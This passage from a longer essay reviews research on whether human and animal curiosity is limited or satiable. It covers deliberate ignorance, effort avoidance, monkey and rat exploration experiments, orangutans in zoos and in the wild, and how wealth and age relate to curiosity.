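People sometimes choose not to learn something even when learning it would take little or no effort, which is called deliberate ignorance. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero (2017), in *Cassandra's regret*, surveyed representative samples of more than 2,000 adults in Germany and Spain about events in their future. Between 85% and 90% would not want to know about bad events, such as when their partner would die or whether their marriage would end in divorce. Between 40% and 70% would not want to know about good ones, such as what they were getting for Christmas. Only about 1% wanted to know about every event in the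 survey.

These figures show that very few people want to know everything. They don't show that people have little curiosity, because people had other reasons for refusing. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero attribute most of the refusals to fear of regret. A man who learned that he would be divorced in ten years might wish for the rest of his marriage that he had never asked. They found that people who preferred ignorance were more averse to risk and more likely to buy life and legal insurance, which fits a wish to avoid regret. They also found that older people were less willing than younger ones to learn when they would die.

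People who don't want to know what they are getting for Christmas have a different motive. They want to keep the suspense until Christmas morning, when they do want to find out. Similarly, someone who refuses to hear the score of a match he has recorded would be annoyed if the recording stopped before the end. His refusal is a sign of curiosity, since he would feel no suspense if he didn't care about the result.

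People at risk of Huntington's disease face a real choice about whether to learn their future, unlike people answering hypothetical survey questions. The disease is fatal, has no cure, and usually begins in middle age. Each child of an affected parent has a one in two chance of inheriting it, and since 1993 a reliable genetic test has been able to show whether they have. Before the test existed, most people at risk said in surveys that they would take it. In most countries with good figures, only 5% to 25% have done so.

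Fear is the obvious explanation, since a bad result would take away hope without offering treatment. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, found that untested people at risk of Huntington's disease were too optimistic about their chances and made plans, such as for retirement, as if they didn't have it. By declining the test, they gave up practical information as well as the satisfaction of knowing. People whose relatives carry a mutation that raises the risk of breast cancer are more willing to be tested, probably because they can act on the result. People at risk of Huntington's disease dread what the answer might be, but many of them presumably still think about the question every day.

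A fourth motive is to avoid responsibility. In a common experiment, a woman chooses between $6 and $5 for herself. A stranger gets $5 if she takes one amount and $1 if she takes the other, and a coin toss has already decided which. She can find out by pressing a button, free of charge. If she doesn't, she can take the $6 and tell herself she meant no harm. In *Ignorance by choice* (2023), Vu, Soraperra and colleagues combined experiments of this kind, with 6,531 participants in total, and found that 40% chose not to know. People behaved generously 15.6 percentage points less often when they could stay ignorant than when they were told.

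Some of the 40% may have been in a hurry or not have cared about the stranger, but the pattern suggests that many were looking for an excuse. This matters for ethics, but it is weak evidence about curiosity, because hardly anyone would wonder about a stranger's $4 for its own sake. The research on deliberate ignorance shows that people reject particular knowledge that would frighten them, spoil a pleasure or oblige them to act. Most knowledge, such as why the sky is blue, does none of these things.

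### What people will give up to know something useless

If most people wanted only limited knowledge, we would expect them not to pay for information they can't use. Chen, YeckehZaare and Zhang (2018) tested this in *Real or bogus*, as part of a study of how people fall for fraudulent emails. The participants, 811 finance and business staff at an American university, made choices in ten lotteries, and a computer picked one to decide their winnings. They learned how much they had won, but not which lottery it came from. They could then state the most they would pay to find out, up to $4. The computer picked a random price and sold them the information at that price if they had offered more, so they had no reason to understate the amount they would pay.

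The information couldn't change anyone's winnings, but 55% offered to pay something for it. Some of them may have wanted to check that the computer had paid them correctly. The information was also very dull, so the other 45% might well have paid for something more interesting. The experiment shows that many people have some curiosity about almost anything, but it gives little indication of how strong that curiosity is, because the 55% counts an offer of a few cents the same as an offer of $4.

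People will also risk pain to satisfy their curiosity. *The seductive lure of curiosity* (FitzGibbon, Lau and Murayama, 2020) describes a study by Hsee and Ruan in which people could click joke pens, some of them rigged to give an electric shock. People clicked more pens when they didn't know which ones would shock them. The same thing happened with recordings of fingernails on a chalkboard and with pictures of insects. In a study by Lau and colleagues, people risked electric shocks to learn how a magic trick worked or to get the answer to a trivia question. Some of the same reward areas of the brain were active whether they took the risk out of curiosity or for food.

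Curiosity can outweigh the fear of regret. In another experiment that FitzGibbon and colleagues describe, people played a game in which they had to stop before a balloon burst, and could then find out how much more they might have won. They spent physical effort, time and money to find out, although the information was useless to them and made them feel worse. FitzGibbon and colleagues think curiosity involves an urge like a craving, which can be strong even when people don't expect to enjoy the result, and suggest that it is strongest when the information is available at once. If so, the German and Spanish surveys may overstate how many people would refuse. Someone who says she wouldn't want to know when she will die might find it harder to resist opening an envelope on her kitchen table that contained the date. The low uptake of the Huntington's test shows that many people can resist, but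 nobody can take that test on impulse.

People can crave one answer without wanting much knowledge in general. Clicking a pen takes a second, and the person who does it may never wonder how the pen works. The best evidence against the view would be that people think hard to satisfy their curiosity. *Curiosity overpowers cognitive effort avoidance tendencies* (Spitzer, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this, each with about 60 people. Participants rated how curious they were about 20 trivia questions. To see an answer, they had to watch clouds of moving dots and say whether the dots that moved together were going up or down. This is tiring when only a quarter or a fifth of the dots move together.

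In the first experiment, people could do the dot task and see the answer if they got at least 70% right, or skip the question. They skipped 61% of the questions, but an increase of one standard deviation in curiosity tripled the odds that they would try for the answer. Skipping also saved time, so in the second experiment those who didn't want the answer had to do an easy version of the task that took just as long. People chose the hard version, with the answer, about half the time, and the same increase in curiosity multiplied the odds of that choice by about four.

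In the third experiment, people saw the answer whichever version of the task they did. They chose the easy version 58% of the time, and curiosity did not affect their choice. People therefore worked harder for an answer only when they were curious and had no easier way to get it. They also needed to believe the work would succeed. In the second experiment, people who had just failed the hard task were less likely to choose it again, especially when they were curious about the answer.

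The paper's title is slightly overstated. The preference for the easy version in the third experiment was not statistically significant, so there may have been little reluctance for curiosity to overpower. The dots were also unrelated to the questions, and as Spitzer and colleagues point out, effort may feel different when it is part of finding out, as it is in a crossword. But the results are enough to reject the strongest form of the view, that people avoid thinking whenever they can. They fit a more moderate form, that people are willing to think to get an answer but often decide that a trivia question isn't worth the effort.

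### How much people differ

Some people hardly seem to notice the effort of thinking. In 1982 the psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty published a questionnaire to measure need for cognition, the enjoyment of hard thinking. People rate how much they agree with statements such as "I only think as hard as I have to". University teachers scored higher than assembly-line workers, but this doesn't show whether people who enjoy thinking become academics or academic work leads people to enjoy it.

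The scores also predict some choices. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which people with a higher need for cognition were more likely to take on mental effort. In Vogel's experiment, when the memory task was hardest and the heat was strongest, people with high scores were more likely to choose the task over the heat. Vogel and colleagues call this result preliminary because 39 people are too few to compare individuals reliably.

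People differ a lot within a single experiment. In Kool's subtraction experiment, one person chose the easier problems 99% of the time and others chose them half the time. A figure such as 68% is therefore an average of people who almost always avoid effort and people who don't mind it. Need for cognition is a relative measure, so it can show that one person likes thinking more than another, but not how much thinking either wants.

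An overall score may also hide what people care about. Allport made an exception for people's most intense interests, and someone who avoids thinking at work may spend his evenings comparing cricketers' batting averages. The experiments on effort measure how people respond to tasks a psychologist has chosen, and trivia ratings show that no subject interests everyone. Most people probably want only limited knowledge of most subjects, but it is much less clear that they feel this way about every subject.

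### Whether faster thought would make thinking cheaper

If people avoid thinking because it is slow and tiring, those with faster minds might avoid it less. Kool's subtraction experiment gives this some support. People who were slower at the harder problems avoided them more, with a strong correlation of 0.70. But there were only 16 people, and some may have been slow because they had avoided the harder problems and so had less practice at them. *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance* reports that, among about 800 people, those with higher IQs avoided effort slightly more, a weak correlation of 0.21. Perhaps they were quicker to notice which option was easier. *Is it cognitive effort you measure?* mentions some evidence that people who notice the difference avoid effort more. Neither the subtraction experiment nor the IQ study measured the same person at two speeds.

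The opportunity-cost theory gives a clearer answer, which depends on what else the person could be doing. Suppose that a woman wants to read a history of the French Revolution, which would take her ten hours. Let w be the value to her of an hour spent on the best alternative. The book then costs her 10w. If her mind speeds up so that she reads s times as fast, and an hour of the alternative becomes g times as valuable, the cost becomes:

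(10/s) × gw = 10w × (g/s)

If her alternative to reading is planning her garden, which also takes thought, doubling the speed of her mind doubles both s and g. She reads the book in five hours, but she could have planned twice as much of her garden in that time as before, so the book's total opportunity cost is unchanged. Each minute of reading has twice the opportunity cost, so on this theory reading should feel harder, though for half as long. If the alternative is lying in the sun, g stays at 1 and the book's total opportunity cost falls by half.

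Thinking is also hard because people can hold only a few things in mind at once. A person who has to remember four items might find it no easier if she thought twice as fast. If she could hold more in mind, she might plan the garden while she read, and the two would no longer compete for her attention.

A woman whose mind doubled in speed might not read more books. Kool and Botvinick (2014) treated mental effort as a choice between labour and leisure, the way economists treat paid work. When a worker's hourly pay rises, she may work longer because each hour earns her more, or work less because she can now afford the time off. The woman with the faster mind faces a similar choice. She can read two books in the ten hours that one used to take, or read one and spend the rest of the day in the sun.

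## Does curiosity run down with use?

A long spell of exploring should weaken curiosity if curiosity is an appetite, but strengthen it if knowledge breeds curiosity. In the mid-twentieth century, psychologists tested this on rats and monkeys, which they could leave with the same maze, puzzle or window for hours at a time, day after day.

### Monkeys with puzzles and windows

In 1950 Harry Harlow, a psychologist at Wisconsin, gave monkeys simple mechanical puzzles. They learned to take the puzzles apart, although he gave them no food or other reward for it. *Reinforcing Properties of Arousal* (Glickman, 1958) recounts that making the monkeys hungry seemed to interfere with their learning. Monkeys would dismantle the same puzzle over and over. The encyclopedia article *Stimulation Drives* reports that they will keep handling such devices throughout a ten-hour session, but that how much they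 handle them over several days depends heavily on how familiar the objects already are.

Harlow's colleague Robert Butler built a dimly lit box with opaque walls and two small doors, one yellow and one blue. Only the blue door was unlocked, and a monkey that pushed it open could look out at the laboratory for about 30 seconds. *The Motivation of Behavior* (Brown, 1961) describes how the monkeys learned to ignore the yellow door and open the blue one, with no apparent reward except the view.

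In 1954 Butler and Harlow tested how long monkeys would keep opening a door to look out. Some worked for four hours a day on five days, and others worked in one continuous session until they stopped. Most kept opening the door for many hours without slowing down, and Butler and Harlow called this kind of exploration "extremely resistant to satiation". The next year, Butler and Alexander watched monkeys for ten hours a day over six days. The monkeys spent about 40% of the time looking out, and they seemed to work for a roughly fixed amount of looking each day.

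These findings can both be true. A monkey that settles for a fixed amount must in some sense have had enough, but that amount was 40% of ten hours, or four hours. A monkey in the four-hour sessions could have looked out the whole time without exceeding it. A daily limit also doesn't mean that the desire is running out, any more than a daily limit on food does.

It is less clear that the monkeys were working towards a daily amount. They may just have looked out about 40% of the time, however long they were in the box. Every session lasted ten hours, so either explanation would give the same total. The table shows how many hours a monkey would spend looking out under each explanation if the sessions were shorter or longer.

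| Length of session | If the monkey wants four hours a day | If it looks out 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | Up to 4 | 1.6 |
| 10 hours | 4 | 4 |
| 16 hours | 4 | 6.4 |

The monkeys' behaviour during the day favours the second explanation. According to Glickman, they looked out as much late in a session as early on, whereas a monkey with a daily target would probably slow down as it approached the target. Other experiments favour the first. When experimenters shut monkeys in an empty, lit box for two, four or eight hours before unlocking the door, the ones that had waited longer opened it more often, much as an animal eats more after a fast. Rats that controlled the lights in their cages gave themselves almost the same amount of light every day. But the rats may have wanted light for reasons other than curiosity, and the monkeys that waited longer may have opened the door more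 because they were lonely.

The view from the window also kept changing and often included other monkeys, which always attracted a lot of interest. A toy train was a strong attraction too, but a bowl of fruit was less rewarding, according to a caption in Macmillan's *Brain Maintenance*. In a related experiment, monkeys alone in a soundproofed box preferred a lever that let them hear twelve seconds of noise from the colony to one that did nothing. They pressed it as often at the end of a long series of weekly sessions as at the start.

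The monkeys' persistence is good evidence that diversive curiosity can last for hours when there is always something new to see. It is much weaker evidence about specific curiosity, because the monkeys never had to keep looking at something they had already understood. They also had almost nothing else to do, whereas a wild monkey that had to find food and avoid rivals might spend much less than 40% of its day watching a laboratory.

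### Rats that tire of a place

A maze changes much less than a room full of monkeys, and rats lose interest in it sooner. In 1918 Karl Lashley ran 49 rats through a simple maze in which one turn led to food and the other to a dead end. On the first run, 25 rats chose correctly and ate the food. On the next run, eight of them made the same turn and 17 went to the side they hadn't seen. If they had chosen at random, there would have been about a one in twenty chance of 17 or more switching, so this result alone is only suggestive. But other researchers confirmed it. In a 1934 experiment with four routes to food, 43% of the rats used all four, compared with the 9% expected by chance.

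The rats might have been tired of turning the same way. To test this, Montgomery and Glanzer separately used a cross-shaped maze, with starting boxes at the north and south ends and goal boxes at the east and west. A rat that starts in the south and turns left arrives in the west. If it starts its next run in the north and turns left again, it arrives in the east. The rats made the same turn twice and ended up in the other box, so they were tired of the place rather than the movement.

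Murray Glanzer explained this in *Stimulus satiation* (1953) by proposing that an animal satiates on whatever it is exposed to, and that the more satiated it is, the less likely it is to respond to that thing again. Consistent with this, Brown reports that rats were more likely to switch sides if the experimenter had kept them in the first goal box for longer, and less likely to switch if they had spent longer outside the maze between runs. Satiation therefore builds up with exposure and wears off with rest.

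Being attracted to what is new is different from avoiding what is old. *Stimulation Drives* describes an experiment in which rats waited behind a glass door at the foot of a T-shaped maze, from which they could see one white arm and one black arm. The experimenter then replaced one arm so that both were the same colour, and let the rats go. The rats had looked at both colours for equally long, so they should have had no preference if they were only avoiding the familiar. Almost every rat entered the changed arm, so they were drawn to what was new.

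Rats sniff and touch a new object in their cage much less after the first few minutes, but another new object immediately revives their interest. Chimpanzees also soon lose interest in one object and start handling the next. Ivan Pavlov found that a normal dog stops turning towards a faint or moderate sound after three to five repetitions, while dogs without cerebral hemispheres kept responding to repeated sounds that were strong enough. This suggests that a dog's loss of interest comes partly from its brain, and not just from fatigue in its ears or muscles.

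Two of Brown's other observations give more reason to think that curiosity could run out. Exploration recovers after a rest, but seldom completely. And when an animal loses interest in one set of objects, it also becomes less interested in similar ones. Suppose that a rat's interest in a maze falls by half during each session and that a night's rest restores four fifths of the loss. The rat starts the second day at 90% of its original interest and the third at 81%, and after ten sessions it starts at about 35%. If this loss also spread to everything the rat might explore, a long enough life would end in something like lifetime satiation. But the loss spreads to similar things, and the experiments with new objects show that a different one can quickly restore exploration.

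### When exploration doesn't fall

Glickman compared the published studies and found them hard to reconcile. In some, exploration fell during each session but had fully recovered by the next. In others, it fell both during sessions and from one session to the next. In Butler's two studies with his colleagues, it did not fall at all, and a few researchers found that it rose. Montgomery's maze experiments alone had produced three different patterns.

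Some of the disagreement is probably due to whether the animals had a choice. Glickman cites work by Welker in which rats could either explore a new place or stay in a familiar enclosure. They explored more as each session went on, and more in later sessions than in earlier ones. When Welker forced rats into the same apparatus, they explored less as the session went on, and the amount they explored didn't change from one session to the next.

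Fear may explain why rats that have somewhere to retreat explore slowly at first. Animals are often wary of strange things. When Charles Darwin put a live snake in a loosely closed paper bag at the London Zoo, monkey after monkey came to peep inside, although they were terrified of snakes. Brown describes experiments in which animals explored a frightening object more and more at first, and then less. The usual interpretation is that they explored more as their fear faded, then less as the object stopped being new. An experiment that ended too soon would record only the rise, which would look like evidence that exploring makes animals more curious.

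The surroundings matter too. Monkeys explored a bare activity cage less as the session went on, but their interest didn't decline this way at Butler's window. Glickman suspected that some experiments had been too short to show a decline. He guessed that an animal would lose interest in even the most complex apparatus anyone had used if it were exposed to it every day for a year. That is plausible, but an animal bored with one apparatus may still be curious about other things.

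### Trouble for drive theory

These experiments were hard to reconcile with Clark Hull's version of drive-reduction theory, which then dominated psychology and held that animals learn whatever reduces a drive. A monkey learns which door to open to look out of a window, even though looking doesn't make it less hungry or thirsty. It also soon opens the door again, which would be odd if looking had just satisfied a drive to look. Several researchers added a curiosity drive to the theory, along with drives to manipulate things and to look at them. Brown objected that this was often circular, because researchers inferred a curiosity drive when an animal approached a strange object and fear when it stayed away.

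Brown defended drive reduction with a simpler explanation. Being shut in a dim box may make a monkey mildly anxious, and seeing other monkeys or the familiar laboratory may reassure it. Monkeys wouldn't learn to open a door to see a large dog or to hear recordings of a colony where monkeys were being attacked, neither of which would have reassured them. He also pointed out that the view can't make a monkey open the door, because the monkey can't see it until the door is open. Something else must prompt the monkey, such as anxiety, noises from outside or the expectation of seeing something.

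His objection is fair, and it weakens the window experiments as evidence of curiosity. But anxiety doesn't explain well why rats left a known source of food to try the other side of a maze, or why monkeys dismantled puzzles. It also doesn't easily explain why the monkeys in the window experiments kept looking out day after day, since they should have become less anxious as they got used to the box.

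The psychologist Robert White took such findings as a sign that the theory needed a different kind of motive. In *Motivation reconsidered* (1959), he proposed that animals and people have an urge towards competence, the ability to deal effectively with their surroundings, and he called this urge effectance. According to Wikiversity's *Effectance motivation* (2021), he argued that exploration, play and mastery couldn't be explained as making up a deficit, as a habit learned through association with other rewards, or as relief from anxiety. Deci and Ryan (2000) say the failure to explain such behaviour helped psychologists recognise intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake.

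Unlike curiosity, White's proposal could explain why a monkey would take apart the same puzzle for the fiftieth time. The monkey is unlikely to learn much about how the puzzle works, but it may enjoy being good at it. If so, Harlow's monkeys are better evidence that the pleasure of doing things is hard to exhaust than that curiosity is hard to exhaust. However, a psychologist can describe almost any play as practice at dealing with the world, so it is hard to say what behaviour would count against White's theory.

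A motive for competence also has no obvious point at which it must stop. Hunger ends when the stomach is full, but a child who has learned to ride a bicycle can try riding it without hands. She may, however, be content just to ride it to school.

### Curiosity over minutes and hours in people

Like rats, people tend to vary their choices when they repeatedly face the same kind of choice, and Glickman reports that tiring of a particular response explains little of this variation. But people can also be curious about something they have only read about, and this curiosity can disappear surprisingly fast.

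Dan and colleagues tested their distinction between a hot urge to know something and a cooler, steadier interest in a series of experiments with 702 people. Participants chose between the answer to a question that aroused a strong urge, such as how an actor lost a finger, and the answer to one that aroused strong interest, such as how anaesthetics work. They were more likely to choose the first kind of answer when they would receive it immediately than when they would receive it later.

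Molnar and Golman (2024) had predicted a similar effect in *Impatience for information*. They argued that curiosity is highly transient, so people should be keener on an answer they can have at once than on one they must wait for, even if the delay makes it no less useful. This matters for measuring satiation, because an experimenter who makes people wait and then finds that they no longer want the answer may wrongly conclude that their curiosity was satisfied. The urge has faded without being satisfied, and the interest may still be there. Dan's results are indirect evidence of this fading, because they come from people's choices between answers and don't follow one person's wish to know from hour to hour.

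Asking a question again can either weaken curiosity or strengthen it. Chen, Whatley and colleagues (2025), in *Does repetition enhance curiosity to learn trivia question answers*, showed people some trivia questions repeatedly. In their first experiment, people were more curious about the questions that were relatively new to them, as Glanzer's theory predicts. In the second, people guessed the answers before studying them, and they were more curious about the repeated questions. Their curiosity rose each time a question appeared. Chen and her co-authors suggest that people may have become eager to find out whether they had guessed right. The effect of repetition therefore depends on what people are doing while they repeat something, much as it mattered whether Welker's rats had a choice.

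New answers don't seem to exhaust people's curiosity quickly either, judging by Fastrich and Murayama's readers and Liquin and Lombrozo's findings on related questions. But ten short passages about a country aren't much to read, and one related question is only one of many that could follow an answer. A better test would let people ask whatever they liked next, for a whole day, and record when and why they stopped.

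People's online habits are hard to interpret as a natural version of that test. Suppose a man flicks through forty short videos and abandons most of them after a few seconds. On Glanzer's account, he satiates on each video and moves on because he still wants something new. On Seiler and Dan's account, boredom may be pushing him away from each video without his wanting to know anything in particular. Or he may leave each video too soon to become curious about it. If he puts his phone away more bored than when he picked it up, it isn't because he has learned enough to satisfy his curiosity.

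### One question, one day and one life

The experiments with trivia and feedback provide most of the evidence that people can satisfy their curiosity about a single question. In the animal studies, interest in one object can fade within minutes. But fading interest doesn't prove that curiosity has been satisfied, because people can also lose interest in a question by forgetting it, as in the marmalade example.

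Short-term satiation with a particular place or object is well established. It builds up with exposure, wears off with rest and fades quickly when something new appears. There is much less evidence that a day of exploring reduces the wish to explore anything at all. Monkeys watched a changing scene through a window for hours with no sign of such a decline, and when those in the continuous session finally stopped, they may have been tired or sleepy. An experimenter could test this by offering the animal something completely different at the moment it stopped. If it got up to look, that would show it was not too tired to explore and had lost interest only in the view through the window.

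None of these experiments shows lifetime satiation, and none lasted long enough to rule it out. Butler and Alexander's monkeys had 60 hours in the box, and most of the human studies fit into a single session. Nobody seems to have given animals or people a steady supply of new and varied things to learn for years, then checked whether those who had learned most wanted to learn less. It is also unknown whether the small losses that remain after a rest add up across different topics, so that a botanist who had tired of mosses after forty years would also be less curious about the stars.

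## Does curiosity grow when people have safety, wealth and time?

A farmer who never looks at the stars may not care about them, or she may be too tired after fourteen hours in the fields. Nobody can tell which by watching her. If she had a secure income and free evenings, she might buy a telescope, or she might still ignore the stars. Aristotle's claim that inquiry has to wait for comfort implies that curiosity should grow as danger and hunger recede. The view that curiosity evolved through a trade-off between its benefits and drawbacks implies the same, but only if curiosity can adjust within a lifetime. If selection instead fixed curiosity at a level that suited hard conditions, a comfortable person would be no more curious than a desperate one.

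### Orangutans in the forest and in the zoo

The biologist Caroline Schuppli once left a red flag, plastic flowers and fruit, and a stuffed toy in a Sumatran forest to see how wild orangutans would react. In the Max Planck Society's *Curious kids*, she recalls them making huge circles through the forest to avoid the objects. In *Contrasting responses to novelty by wild and captive orangutans*, Forss, Schuppli and colleagues (2015) showed new objects to wild orangutans in Borneo and Sumatra and to orangutans in two zoos. The zoo animals approached at once, while the wild ones came gradually closer over several months but avoided touching the objects. One object was a small platform shaped like an orangutan's nest, and only one wild orangutan touched it, according to Scientific American's *Where Creativity Comes From*.

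Wild orangutans might be just as curious as those in zoos but more afraid. In *Wild and zoo-housed orangutans differ in how they explore objects*, Laumer, Kansal and colleagues (2025) largely kept fear from affecting the comparison by recording how the animals handled things they met every day, such as bark and leaves in the forest and the regular enrichment objects in four zoos. In about 12,000 episodes of exploration, the zoo orangutans used 123 different actions and the wild ones 63. The zoo orangutans also explored more often and did more with natural objects that both groups had. But once wild orangutans began to explore something, they continued for as long as zoo orangutans did, typically about 30 seconds.

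Orangutans in zoos have no predators, plenty of food and time, and regular contact with people, so comparing them with wild orangutans can't by itself show which of these matters. The way exploration changes with age suggests that time and energy do. In the forest, exploration fell almost to zero at around eight years old, when the young stop suckling and must find all their own food. Zoo orangutans of that age explored a great deal, although their mothers had weaned them earlier. But zoo orangutans also spend more time on the ground, where they have both hands free, while wild ones need to hold on to branches.

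Contact with people may also matter. In *Orientation toward humans predicts cognitive performance in orang-utans*, Damerius, Forss and colleagues (2017) left 103 captive orangutans alone with a box of honey that they could reach only with tools. Those that had earlier shown more interest in an unfamiliar person tried a greater variety of actions on the box, though this interest accounted for only 11% of the variation. Whether they had been raised by their mothers, by human keepers or in the wild before capture made no measurable difference.

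Orangutans' interest in people was unrelated to how quickly they touched new food or a new toy, which is evidence against the idea that bold orangutans simply like both people and puzzles. Damerius and her co-authors think that young orangutans learn from their mothers what is worth exploring, and that people can take over this role. The few orangutans that had grown up entirely in the forest showed little interest in people, however long they had since lived at a rescue station. If the same is true of exploration, making an adult safe may increase its curiosity much less than raising it in safety would. *Captivity and habituation to humans raise curiosity in vervet monkeys* also suggests that familiarity with people has an effect of its own on curiosity.

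Food has a less consistent effect. For *Ecological, social, and intrinsic factors affecting wild orangutans' curiosity*, Schuppli, Nellissen and colleagues (2023) hung a hollow log containing honey in the trees on 170 occasions. Orangutans looked at it on 68% of those occasions but touched it on only 8%, often with a tool. When more trees were in fruit, they looked for longer but were slower to approach. Looking time is probably better evidence of curiosity than speed of approach, because a well-fed animal has less reason to hurry towards honey. Food was never very scarce in this forest during the study, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of hunger. *Animal and human innovation* describes the evidence as mixed on whether scarcity drives animals to invent things. In one analysis of capuchins, orangutans and chimpanzees, a shortage of preferred food didn't lead to more tool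 use.

*The reluctant innovator* (2016), by the primatologist Carel van Schaik and his colleagues, suggests that our ancestors may have become more curious once they were almost safe from predators, shortly before the burst of creativity that archaeologists call the Upper Palaeolithic Revolution. This is speculative, since bones and tools don't record curiosity, and some archaeologists think the new tools and art appeared gradually. The orangutans are good evidence that a species can have much more capacity for exploration than it shows in the wild, but they don't show that curiosity keeps growing indefinitely, because even the safest zoo gives an orangutan a limited amount to explore.

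### Working for free food

Animals will often work for food when the same food is available free nearby, a behaviour called contrafreeloading. A rat may press a lever for pellets with a full bowl beside it. Researchers first described the behaviour in rats in the 1960s, and *Contrafreeloading Indicating the Behavioural Need to Forage* lists later reports from crows, giraffes, fighting fish and many other animals. In a study described in *Applied behavior analysis and the zoo*, maned wolves got half their diet by searching for food that keepers had scattered among plants, although they could have eaten from a tray.

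One explanation is that the animals are gathering information. A wolf that knows where else to find food will be better off if the tray is empty tomorrow. *Working for food is related to range use in free-range broiler chickens* describes an experiment that supports this, in which gerbils preferred food that was hard to reach when it was hidden, but took the easy food when they could see both. If they had simply enjoyed the work, they should have chosen the harder food both times.

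*Food Grinding Behavior* reports that hunger makes the behaviour less common. On this explanation, only a well-fed animal can spare time for information that may be useful later. The finding is some of the clearest evidence that meeting a need frees animals to explore more. However, the hungry rats that explored before eating show that hunger doesn't suppress curiosity altogether.

Having plenty of food doesn't always make animals more curious, either. Delgado, Han and Bain (2021), in *Domestic cats (Felis catus) prefer freely available food*, found that cats would rather not work for their meals. *Domestic pet dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) do not show a preference* reports that dogs were willing to work for food but didn't prefer to. On the information account, animals that don't depend on searching for unpredictable food have less reason to investigate other sources. Pets may be an example,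 since people feed them every day. If so, safety and plenty could eventually make some kinds of human curiosity pointless, such as wondering where wild raspberries grow when there is a well-stocked supermarket nearby.

### Whether wealth makes people more exploratory

In *Psychological origins of the Industrial Revolution* (2019), the cognitive scientist Nicolas Baumard argued that wealth changes what people want. He proposed that innovation sped up in eighteenth-century England partly because the English were richer than any earlier population. As in the example of the forager and the valley, people who expect to eat tomorrow and to live a long time can risk being patient, being optimistic and trying new things. Baumard thinks human psychology adjusts to local conditions, so curiosity could rise within a few generations without genetic change.

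Edgar Dubourg and Baumard applied the idea to fiction in *Why imaginary worlds?* (2022). They argued that stories set in invented places, such as Tolkien's Middle-earth, appeal to a taste for exploration that evolved because it led animals to new territory and resources. They expected these stories to appeal most to people strongly inclined to explore, including the young and the well-off, and to become more popular as societies grow richer.

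*Exploratory preferences explain the human fascination for imaginary worlds in fictional stories* gathers evidence that wealth and exploration go together. People from richer families score higher on questionnaires about openness to new experiences, as do people in richer countries. Openness is also less likely to decline later in people with higher incomes. In a foraging game, people who had suffered more hardship as children stayed longer with each source of food, which left less time to look for others.

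Nearly all of this evidence is correlational. Open-minded people may choose better-paid careers, or parents may pass on both money and openness. Openness also includes a taste for art and fantasy, so it is only a rough measure of curiosity. *Curiosity across the adult lifespan* (Whatley, Murayama and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey that measured curiosity more directly. In it, 1,218 Americans completed a curiosity questionnaire and rated how much they wanted to know the answers to 63 trivia questions. Household income had a correlation of 0.06 with the questionnaire scores and 0.03 with the trivia ratings, so it accounted for less than half of one per cent of the variation in either measure.

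This counts against the idea that curiosity keeps rising as people get richer, but not against the idea that it rises as people escape poverty. The average household in the survey earned about $61,000 a year, and few Americans face the hunger or early death that Baumard's argument is about. A better test would give money to randomly chosen people who are very poor and measure their curiosity some years later.

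The historical evidence has similar difficulties. *Quantifying the scientific revolution*, which Baumard co-wrote, notes that from the seventeenth century the English were richer, healthier, taller and better fed than people in any earlier society, and that richer countries today produce more science. But rich countries can also pay for laboratories and salaries, and science can make a country richer. A society could also have many more scientists without its average citizen becoming more curious.

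In a reply to Dubourg and Baumard, the anthropologist Michelle Scalise Sugiyama objected that organisms do not explore for exploration's sake. She also pointed out that imaginary worlds appear throughout the stories of hunter-gatherers, who use them to pass on facts. If she is right, such stories did not require affluence, and people may value them for what they teach.

Her objection is reasonable as a claim about what exploration is for, since natural selection wouldn't favour wandering that never brought any benefit, and Dubourg and Baumard would accept that. As a claim about what animals want, it conflicts with the finding that rats crossed an electrified grid to reach a new place. But it is still a problem for the affluence hypothesis. If people explore to get particular things, richer people should explore less for whatever they already have. Wealth might then change what people are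 curious about without making them more curious overall.

### More years to live

If curiosity depends on how long people have left to use what they learn, it should decline with age. In Whatley's survey, scores on the questionnaire fell slightly with age (correlation −0.18), but older people were slightly more curious about the trivia (correlation 0.16). The participants were aged 20 to 84 and each answered only once, so some of the differences may come from when they were born rather than from ageing.

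The questionnaire may exaggerate the decline, because half of its items are about the pleasure of learning and the other half are about the discomfort of not knowing. *Curiosity in younger and older adults* (Hirsch, Fisher and Cyr, 2026) reports separate scores for the two halves for 80 people with an average age of 20 and 80 with an average age of 71. The table shows each group's average scores, out of 20 for each half and out of 40 for the total.

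| Part of the questionnaire | Younger adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure of learning | 15.2 | 16.1 |
| Discomfort of not knowing | 12.7 | 10.0 |
| Total | 27.9 | 26.1 |

The total was lower for the older adults because unanswered questions troubled them less, although they enjoyed learning at least as much. They were also more curious about trivia and found the answers more satisfying, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they had learned enough. But they had nearly three more years of education on average, and they had volunteered for a study of trivia. Differences in survival also bias any comparison of this kind. Whatley and colleagues mention a study in which the more curious older adults were more likely to be alive five years later, so a sample of 80-year-olds may contain a larger share of curious people than the same generation did at 60.

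Whatley and her co-authors suggest that older people are curious about trivia because they know more and so can connect a new question to more things. Their data give this little support, since the older participants guessed fewer answers correctly and were less confident. The explanation may still hold for subjects people know well. In a search task the researchers describe, older adults preferred to learn more about one topic, while younger adults preferred to move on to others. Momentary curiosity was lowest in middle age, when many people are both working and raising children, though the researchers found this only in an analysis they hadn't planned.

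The psychologist Laura Carstensen, who developed socioemotional selectivity theory, tested whether people's choice of company depends more on how much longer they expect to live than on their age. She and her colleagues asked people whether they would rather spend half an hour with a close relative, the author of a book they had just read, or a new acquaintance with whom they had a lot in common. Older people usually chose the relative. In a later version, they first imagined that their doctor had told them of a medical advance that would let them live about twenty years longer than they expected, in good health. They then chose much as younger people did.

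The effect also works in reverse. *COVID-19 reduced age differences in social motivation* reports that younger people who imagined having little time left made choices like those of older people. Young people in Hong Kong did much the same without an experimenter's prompting during the 2003 SARS epidemic, when they had reason to think about how fragile life is.

These experiments come closest to offering people a longer life, and they suggest that some goals that seem to fade with age would return if people had more time. That would be hard to explain if older people had lost interest because they had learned enough, since imagining a treatment doesn't change what they know. But the experiments measured whom people wanted to see, not what they wanted to know. Someone who chooses an acquaintance instead of her sister may do so because she wants a friend. People imagining twenty extra years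 also can't know how they would feel after fifteen of them.

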